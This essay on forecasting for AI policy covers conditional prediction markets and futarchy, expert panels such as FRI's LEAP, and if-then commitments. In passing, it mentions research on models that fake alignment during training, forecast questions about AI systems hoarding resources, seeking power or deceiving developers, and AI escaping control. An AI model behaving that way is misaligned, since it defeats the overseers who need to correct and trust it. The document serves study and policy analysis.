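Suppose the US Congress must decide by 30 June 2027 on a bill that would require companies to get a licence before training the most powerful AI models. An exchange opens two markets on whether an AI system will cause an incident that kills at least 100 people by the end of 2030. Bets in one market count only if the bill passes, and bets in the other count only if it doesn't. Contracts cost 6 cents in the first market and 10 cents in the second, and each pays $1 if the incident happens. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts in both markets pays $60 and $100, with these results:

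| What happens | "If the bill passes" market | "If it doesn't pass" market |
|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, incident | Receives $1,000, a profit of $940 | Gets her $100 back |
| Bill passes, no incident | Loses $60 | Gets her $100 back |
| Bill doesn't pass, incident | Gets her $60 back | Receives $1,000, a profit of $900 |
| Bill doesn't pass, no incident | Gets her $60 back | Loses $100 |

The refunds let her ignore the chance that the bill passes and think only about what would follow if it did. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson builds the same bets by splitting a dollar. The exchange sells a pair of claims for $1. One pays $1 if the bill passes, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the exchange takes no risk. It can split each claim again by whether the incident happens.

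If a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes trades at 40 cents, and one that pays $1 if the bill passes and an incident happens trades at 2.4 cents, the implied chance of an incident given the bill is 2.4/40, or 6%. If the matching contracts for the bill failing trade at 60 cents and 6 cents, the implied chance without the bill is 10%. An ordinary market on the incident would show only the overall chance, 8.4%.

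Supporters of decision markets would interpret the gap between 6% and 10% as traders' estimate that the law would prevent four incidents in every hundred such situations. That interpretation could be wrong, because confounding can make a conditional forecast differ from a causal one.

Even with a correct estimate of the gap, officials would have to weigh the bill's benefits against its costs. If they value the harm from an incident at $200 billion, cutting its probability by four points is worth $8 billion, and the law might cost more than that in delayed products. Hanson would include both effects by having contracts pay in proportion to measured national welfare. If a welfare index runs from 0 to 100 and a contract pays one cent per point, prices of 71 cents with the bill and 70 cents without it would imply that the bill raises expected welfare by one point.

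Refunds also make research less profitable. Suppose the trader believes that the chance of an incident given the bill is really 9%. She expects to make $30 on her 1,000 contracts if the bill passes, but with only a 40% chance of that, her expected profit is $12. If the bill had a 2% chance of passing, her expected profit would be 60 cents. Prices are therefore likely to be least reliable for options that nobody expects to be chosen. This is a problem for futarchy, which Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism* works best for ideas outside the range that politicians normally consider. A sponsor could spend more on those markets, but would usually be paying for bets that the exchange later cancels.

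### Advice, vetoes and automatic decisions

Governments could give these prices different amounts of power. In the weakest version, legislators look at the two prices and vote however they like. In a stronger version, legislators vote as usual, but a bill can't become law if the prices clearly indicate that welfare would be lower with it than without it. Under full futarchy, a bill becomes law if the prices clearly indicate that welfare would be higher with it.

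A veto could stop a harmful AI law, but it couldn't produce a safeguard that legislators had failed to propose. Full futarchy could, if people outside the legislature were allowed to submit proposals. Both rules need a definition of "clearly", such as a minimum gap that lasts for several weeks, because small price distortions can persist.

Hanson expects organisations to adopt futarchy before governments rely on it widely. In his Overcoming Bias post, he looks for large decisions, outcomes that appear quickly, and measures that are simple, agreed on and hard to sabotage. He also wants enough people to know about a decision for traders to stay anonymous. Decisions to release a frontier model are large, but often only a few employees know the results of the safety tests. Hanson thinks funding decisions are more promising, partly because bosses have never had simple control of their own funding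 and so have less power to lose.

### A trial in AI safety research

In autumn 2025, Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used decision markets to choose research projects for MARS, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), published on 30 September, Geodesic invited anyone to trade on nine proposals on the play-money platform Manifold. The proposals were grouped by who would mentor them, in sets of three, two and four, and Geodesic promised to run the one with the best forecast in each group.

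Traders estimated the chance that each project, if chosen, would achieve five things:

- a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- at least 150 upvotes in that month, if there is a post
- a research paper online within nine months
- acceptance at one of three leading machine-learning conferences within six months of the paper's appearance, if there is a paper
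- at least ten citations within a year of its appearance, if there is a paper

Geodesic ranked the projects by the simple average of the five probabilities. A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, pointed out that this could favour the wrong project. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. B has the higher average on these three measures, 73% against 60%, even though A is twice as likely to end up with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed that B would win but kept the rule because people could easily see which project was leading, and because it thought such a case unlikely.

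A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, which is one remedy for confounding. JasonB, replying for the organisers, said this was unnecessary because the options were similar, the market made the decision, and the mentors were trading too. The last two points are meant to ensure that the price reflects any important information the decision-maker has.

The three winning proposals were to study whether models that fake good behaviour during training keep their original goals, whether language models can monitor their own internal predictions, and whether models resist applying what they learn to tasks that humans can't oversee well. Geodesic announced the winners without giving prices or trading volumes. It cancelled the markets on the other six proposals and left those on the winners locked until their outcomes were known. The research began on 1 December 2025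 and a paper could appear as late as September 2026, so the last bets on citations may not settle until September 2027.

The results will show whether traders were roughly right about three projects, but not whether the markets chose well, because nobody will know how the six rejected projects would have done under the same mentors. Geodesic believed this was the first public use of futarchy to choose concrete research projects, though a commenter had already tried something similar. In *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, he describes opening markets on the results of several experiments on himself and then running two of them.

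### Trials with cryptocurrency

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, provided a larger test in 2025. A play-money market and the network's usual Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and each selected project was to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the projects' "total value locked", which is the value of the cryptocurrency deposited in their services. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

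The market and the council each chose five projects, and agreed on two. Deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst of the eight projects selected. Because only three of each side's picks differed, this is weak evidence that the market chose better and reasonable evidence that it didn't choose much worse.

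Its numerical forecasts were far too high. It predicted that its five projects would gain a total of about $239 million, but according to a reply to the findings they gained about $31 million. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and gained nothing. Optimism suggests that traders had nothing to lose by inflating their predictions, because they were using play money, and that some may have been trying to win grants for projects they favoured. Inflated forecasts do little damage if a funder only needs a ranking and the forecasts are inflated by similar amounts. But a legislator comparing a law's benefits with its costs needs the numbers themselves to be about right.

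A participant in the council's voting also said the comparison with the council was unfair, because the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and that a random selection would have been a better control. Optimism answered that the council had been free to collect its usual applications. More fundamentally, when Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* accounts for how projects were already growing, that earlier growth, rather than the grants, seems to explain their later gains. So a market can be good at finding projects that will grow without helping to decide where a grant would make a difference.

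Other cryptocurrency organisations decide on proposals using the price of their own token. The best known is MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain. Traders buy and sell the token in two conditional markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. The token's price is a simple measure, and the organisation's owners already care about it.

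*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone could exploit such a system. Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes, but the rule requires a price of $1.02 in the "pass" market for the proposal to pass. The consultant offers to buy there at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If other traders sell her 10 million tokens and the proposal passes, she loses $400,000 and collects $1 million. If it fails, the exchange cancels her trades and she loses almost nothing. In an ordinary prediction market, she would have to pay for distorting the price whether or not anybody acted on it, but here she gets a refund if she fails. An AI company waiting for permission to release a profitable model could have far more than $1 million to gain.

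Threats can work even when the prices are accurate. A company could announce that it would move its research abroad if the licensing bill passed. If traders believed the threat, they would correctly expect a worse outcome with the bill, and the prices would favor rejecting it. Legislators give in to such threats too, but they can adopt a policy of refusing, which is impossible under a rule of always following the higher price. The article's remedy is to have trusted reviewers reject abusive proposals before trading starts, but this would give the reviewers some of the power that futarchy was supposed to transfer to markets.

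### Choosing what to measure

An AI company could copy the token system by using its share price as the measure. Hanson favours firms with a public share price as early adopters because the measure is clear and people already trade it heavily. But a share price leaves out most of the harm a company's models do to other people, so markets based on it would help the company act on the same poor incentives more efficiently. For public decisions about AI, somebody has to construct a broader measure.

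Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, imagines how this might look. The story was a winning entry in a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In it, the US Congress no longer passes laws directly. It debates the weights in an index of life expectancy, social trust, GDP and other measures, and laws pass automatically if they have positive market forecasts, respect rights and are easy to understand. Better institutions help governments recognise the danger from AI, and in 2040 they merge the leading labs into one international project. Wagner cautions that things probably won't go as well in reality.

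Hanson argues that a measure of welfare only has to be good enough to settle bets, in reply to people who think welfare is too hard to measure. Economists already recommend policies because they seem to raise GDP, and representatives could add health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment to the measure. He also argues that judging how a whole country has done is easier than working out what would help one person. For example, people in Sweden are fairly clearly more satisfied with their lives on average than people in Ethiopia, even if we don't know what would make a particular Ethiopian more satisfied.

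A single AI rule might have too small an effect on national welfare to show up in market prices. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson proposes using the main markets to approve general policies for judging some decisions by narrower measures. Traders could then bet on how a stadium would affect regional welfare, or how a defence decision would affect the chance of deterring or winning a war. A country could likewise judge AI safeguards by their effect on deaths and financial losses from AI incidents.

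Narrower measures have their own problems. If only incidents count, the best policy is to ban AI, so the measure also needs to include AI's benefits, and voters would have to decide how many deaths a given gain in income is worth. If it counts *reported* incidents, companies can improve their score by reporting fewer. A reader of Hanson's blog also objected that many popular goals, such as stopping global warming, are only means to something else. The same is true of reducing the number of AI models that fail safety tests. Whether that would make people safer is a factual question, and futarchy leaves such questions to markets rather than voters.

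Human extinction is the hardest outcome to include, because nobody would be left to collect a bet on it. Suppose that with the licensing bill, humanity is sure to survive and the welfare index reaches 70. Without the bill, there is a 5% chance of extinction, and otherwise the index reaches 72. If extinction counts as zero, expected welfare without the bill is 0.95 × 72 = 68.4, so the bill is better. But traders care about their winnings only in worlds where they survive, so they would price the contract at 70 cents with the bill and 72 cents without it, and choosing the option with the higher price would mean rejecting the bill.

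Letting traders sell their contracts early doesn't solve this, since their buyers couldn't collect either. Contracts could instead pay out on warning signs that would appear before a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Somebody would then have to decide, without help from the market, how much each sign should count.

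## The case for expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Prediction markets handle some questions badly. For example, nobody who bet on human extinction could collect their winnings. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) pays experts and superforecasters to answer such questions, and publishes their reasons along with their numbers. Some of its projects are panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. Others are tournaments, in which forecasters compete for prizes.

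### What markets leave out

Markets are especially bad at pricing rare events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a global catastrophe within four years, a trader thinks the chance is 0.1%, and a safe account earns 4% a year. A "no" share is worth 0.999/1.04⁴, or about 85 cents, to her today, so she won't bet against the catastrophe until the "yes" price reaches almost 15 cents. The price could stay at 10 cents, a hundred times her own estimate, and she still wouldn't trade. A panel member doesn't have to tie up any money, and she earns the same fee whether she answers 0.1% or 10%.

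Panels can also consider policies that are unlikely to be adopted. Traders in conditional markets have little reason to study these policies, but an organiser can pay a panel to think about a safeguard that no government has proposed.

Unlike a market price, a panel's forecast can also come with an explanation. FRI asks participants in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for a written rationale with each forecast, and the experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words in the first three surveys. An official who doubts a forecast can look in the rationale for the step she disagrees with.

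Policymakers may care who made a forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they sought out the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, presents the views of experts and accurate forecasters only as a starting point for debate: "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here".

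### How LEAP works

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. It looked for computer scientists with many citations or top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, staff who had worked on leading models, and researchers at policy institutes. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. For comparison, FRI surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

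An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, so fees would total about $680,000 if all 339 experts did so. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. Each survey has five or six questions, with background information, past data where available, and resolution criteria.

Panellists answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, which FRI scores using the Brier score. For a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, they usually give a median, a 25th percentile (which they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. For the 25th percentile, the scoring rule penalises an overestimate three times as much as an equally large underestimate. A panellist who answers 9% receives a penalty of 0.75 × 4 = 3 if the true value is 5%, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 if it is 13%.

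This makes honesty the best strategy. If she believes there is a 25% chance that the truth is below 9%, raising her answer slightly from 9% has a 25% chance of increasing her penalty by 0.75 per point and a 75% chance of reducing it by 0.25 per point. These effects cancel out, so she can't improve her expected score by changing her answer.

FRI usually reports the median of the experts' answers, which a few extreme forecasts barely affect. For work hours in 2030, the median was 18%. To show the uncertainty around it, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers and mixed the curves into one distribution, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The variance of the mixture is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. On this question, 53% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them.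 An official who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

Because the panel is ongoing, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can also see which panelists change their minds. Its eighth survey repeated, for the first time, a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### What the panel expects from AI

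The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

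FRI then asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
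| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress is riskier because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a catastrophe of this size. The forecasts in the table are conditional, so they don't show how much a policy of slowing AI would reduce the risk.

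FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. A donor with a view about how fast AI will advance could use that difference to choose between funding work on AI and work on natural pandemics.

The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Without assuming any particular rate of progress, experts expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

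Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its order against foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The order came close to resolving the forecast, but it didn't meet the criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who reads only the headline forecast could easily miss that it covers only initial releases.

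### Finding the warning signs

An official can't wait until 2100 to learn whether a forecast of catastrophe was right, so FRI looked for earlier events that should change the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts to build what they call conditional trees. In an hour-long interview, the expert first estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The expert then named an event, typically by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the expert named a second, for instance by 2050, and then a third.

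The study's eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions from the interviews, and later about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones. They estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would consider extinction if that event happened.

The researchers scored each question by how far its answer could be expected to move the forecaster. If *u* is her present probability of extinction and *v* is her probability after learning the answer, the size of the change is

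*D* = *v* ln(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The question's value of information is the average of *D* over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. FRI then divides this average by the highest value any question could have, −*u* ln *u* − (1 − *u*) ln(1 − *u*), which is the value of learning whether extinction will happen. A question scores 100% if its answer would make her certain whether extinction will happen, and 0% if its answer wouldn't change her forecast.

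For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and the chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or housing at 0.5%. The extinction forecast would rise to 10% if that happened and fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. *D* is 0.367 for "yes" and 0.00015 for "no", so the weighted average is about 0.0020. The maximum is 0.0079, which gives a score of 25%.

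These events scored highest among the superforecasters:

| Event | Deadline | Average chance of happening | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% |
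| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for instance by hoarding resources | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% |

The best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each answered a smaller selection of questions. Their most informative question, which scored 14.7%, was whether by 2070 an AI system will perform well on tests of both general ability and alignment (acting as its developers intend).

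The rankings are fragile. Most of the second event's 3.6% comes from the one superforecaster in the example, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between average scores was statistically significant. But the low scores still suggest that even a well-chosen early question would leave most of the superforecasters' uncertainty unresolved.

To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk for all sixteen combinations of four events. They gave a 2.82% chance to the branch with both the cheap pathogens and the million deaths with an ineffective response. They put the extinction risk in that branch at 6.21%, compared with 0.94% overall. The branch contributes 0.0282 × 6.21, or about 0.18 percentage points, to the total. The other branches, with a combined probability of 97.18%, contribute the remaining 0.76 points, so their risk averages 0.79%.

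If both events happened, these forecasters' estimate of the risk would rise to 6.6 times its current level, but learning that the events won't both happen would lower it only from 0.94% to 0.79%. If all four events in the full tree happened, the estimated risk would rise to about 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require one event to cause the next, so preventing an event on the tree wouldn't necessarily prevent extinction. They acknowledge that the method is labour-intensive and suggest drafting only one or two questions per interview in future.

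### Forecasting the effects of policies

FRI also runs separate studies of single topics, including the biological risks of large language models (Longterm Wiki) and AI's effects on the US economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that arguments about AI and jobs usually mix two disagreements, one about how capable AI will become and another about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate the two, the study had respondents give forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimate the chance of each scenario. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and reached 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary Americans (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

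The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median forecast for annual growth was only 2.5%, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by governments and private firms. Under rapid progress, economists expected annual growth of 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth. They attributed about half of the fall in participation to AI, or around 10 million jobs.

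Economists disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, better tests of AI models won't bring them much closer together. Evidence from firms that have already adopted AI might do more.

Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast how each of six policies would change GDP and labour force participation, once with no assumption about AI and once assuming rapid progress. They asked separately whether respondents supported each policy, which makes sense because an economist might expect a job guarantee to raise employment and still oppose it as too expensive. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, while the public favoured both targeted and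 broad programmes.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already tried to forecast the effects of AI policies on a much smaller scale, in a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and specialists. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how quickly AI took off and whether companies and countries cooperated. Participants identified developments that would lead towards each world, then forecast how US policies and agreements between labs would affect those developments.

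In one surviving result, participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 if the government adopted certain policies on computer hardware, and a 68% chance if it didn't. Being at the forefront meant having trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI system. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one person changing her mind could shift the median noticeably. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The number of leading organisations is also a rough guide to safety, since fewer competitors might mean a less intense race or more power in a few hands.

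### Who joins a panel

Sarma and colleagues list selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the effects of question wording and of any numbers shown with the question. LEAP's recruitment lists contained about 4,000 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. LEAP's other experts came from other sources, such as referrals. People who agree to forecast AI every month may see it differently from those who decline.

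In the first survey by Murphy and colleagues, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers gave less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism and counted each lab employee about twice. The overall results hardly changed.

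The check is reassuring about the traits FRI recorded, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded ones. If the lab employees who know most about a new model stay away, giving their colleagues' forecasts more weight won't recover the missing knowledge. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. Money may tempt insiders into a prediction market, but a panel that respects their obligations has to do without their forecasts.

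*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another survey, shows how much the choice of experts and questions could matter. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see feedback in between. Of its 272 experts, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to be catastrophic if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

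LEAP's experts seem much less worried. They put the chance of a major harmful event by 2050 at 62%, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2031. This implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for all types of AI accident and misuse together, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the Delphi experts had to assume that nobody would act and also counted political harms. Still, an official who had seen only one survey would get a very different impression of what experts believe from an official who had seen only the other.

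### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Unlike a trader, who loses money by being wrong, a LEAP expert who gives a careless answer about 2100 still earns the usual fee of about $167 for the survey. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a survey to express what they want rather than what they expect. FRI has three remedies, and each solves only part of the problem.

FRI pays prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, and plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters differ from the others in their views of the distant future. This comparison helps only if skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. Large prizes for the top few can also encourage forecasters to exaggerate, since a bold forecast may improve their chance of beating everyone else.

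For questions that won't resolve in time, FRI can pay forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If forecasters expect one another to be honest and well informed, each one's own best estimate is a good guess at what the others will say. But this method doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone shares, and a forecaster who knows better would lose money by saying so. None of LEAP's first three surveys used this method, and FRI was still testing versions of it.

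The remaining option is to let the panel settle the question later. In its first survey, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this confuses a share of votes with a probability. An expert might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for "rapid", or because she is sure that 23% of panellists will vote for it and most won't.

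FRI accepted the criticism and corrected its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. It defends the form of the question because the vote in 2030 will give it a result to score forecasts against. In their economic study, Karger and colleagues avoided the confusion by asking directly for the probability of each scenario, but scoring those answers requires agreement on which scenario came true.

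### When debate doesn't bring agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether experts' and superforecasters' views would converge if they argued for long enough. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and had 169 participants, according to Longterm Wiki. Participants estimated the chances of human extinction, and of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity, by several dates up to 2100, from causes including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to persuade one another.

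The experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words over several months and still didn't agree. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%.

A later project brought together smaller groups who disagreed about AI in particular. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried side, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

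FRI considers it useful to find such questions and make each side's reasoning explicit, even if the two sides don't agree. That is a fair defence of the research, but an official still wouldn't know which number to use. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. If a safeguard were worth adopting only when the risk exceeded 5%, the choice of average would determine the decision. It is better to show the official both groups' forecasts so she can see that the decision depends on which group she believes.

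Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller and nearer events. In the 2026 LEAP survey, their forecasts of a major harmful event by 2050 differed by only eight points, and both groups gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict a release by 2030. An official deciding whether to prepare for AI-related accidents would get similar advice from both.

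## The case for rules triggered by forecast risk

An official who receives a forecast still has to decide what to do about it, and companies may press her hard to do nothing. A rule with a set trigger lets her decide in advance which warning will lead to which action. Most existing AI rules of this kind depend on what a model does in tests. Abaluck would tie them to forecasts of disaster, so that regulators could act before a model had demonstrated a dangerous capability.

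### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes commitments that require a developer to delay release or development if a model has a specified capability and the promised safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is advising someone on a chemical or biological weapon well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success, perhaps over 10%. He imagines a user with a college education, $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The developer would have to reliably keep determined users from getting this advice and keep terrorists from stealing the model's weights, which anyone could use to run a copy. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.

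People can support such a commitment even if they disagree about the forecast. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away expects important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind.

Testing is the weak point because nobody can directly test whether a model would enable novices to release a pathogen. Developers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as biology questions, and treat a model's failure on them as evidence of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind this reasoning. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see early signs before a dangerous capability develops.

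Abaluck objects that a demonstrated capability may be a poor proxy for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in a capability that nobody was measuring. For example, a company could test its model carefully for knowledge of viruses while the model was becoming able to speed up AI research.

Karnofsky's partial answer is to leave a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest the capability is near. This works if danger grows gradually and the tests track it. If a model could go from failing the tests to being dangerous in a single training run, the buffer would have to be so wide that safeguards would also apply to many harmless models. Developers also need tests that a safe model would fail, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that these are becoming scarce. Companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some limit,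 and a test that every new model passes can't show that.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them. Nobody had made those commitments, so no company broke a promise. But this suggests that behaviour that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it appears, which is a reason to make the rules binding early. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and wants regulation eventually. Until then, he would let companies include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to overtake them.

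### What companies already have to forecast

Companies use forecasts mainly for planning. In Karnofsky's account, a company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years can work out how quickly to build up its security team. But companies decide whether to stop a release based on test results. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development", or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes frameworks in which "developers prespecify capabilities" and connect test results to decisions about development and release.

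European rules go further. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it divide each major risk into tiers and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also provide "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies must justify each estimate and include its assumptions and uncertainties. Another measure lists "forecasting of general trends", for example in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, as one way to gather information about a risk.

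These duties give the EU's AI Office a forecast without requiring any action in response. A company that expects to reach a new tier in three months has to say so, but the safeguards become due only when a model reaches that tier. The timeline measure also doesn't require companies to report how accurate their earlier estimates were. Regulators could check the estimates themselves by seeing when models reach each tier, though a company that defines its own tiers has some control over that timing.

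Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission is considering industry-wide forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one method would be to combine estimates from different companies. Combined estimates would help officials plan, but an average could hide a single company about to cross a threshold.

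### Forecasters inside the labs

Abaluck proposes a system in which the forecast itself leads to action:

1. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, builds several AI forecasters, called evaluators, on frontier models of different origins.
2. Each evaluator gets read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab.
3. Each evaluator independently forecasts specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the lab carries on with its current and planned work.
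4. A dashboard shows how the probabilities change over time, and a rule written in advance combines them into one headline figure, such as the highest of the separate risks.
5. If the figure crosses a threshold, the lab pauses frontier development and human experts carry out an extensive audit.
6. The lab resumes work once the forecast risk *of resuming* has fallen for a fixed period.

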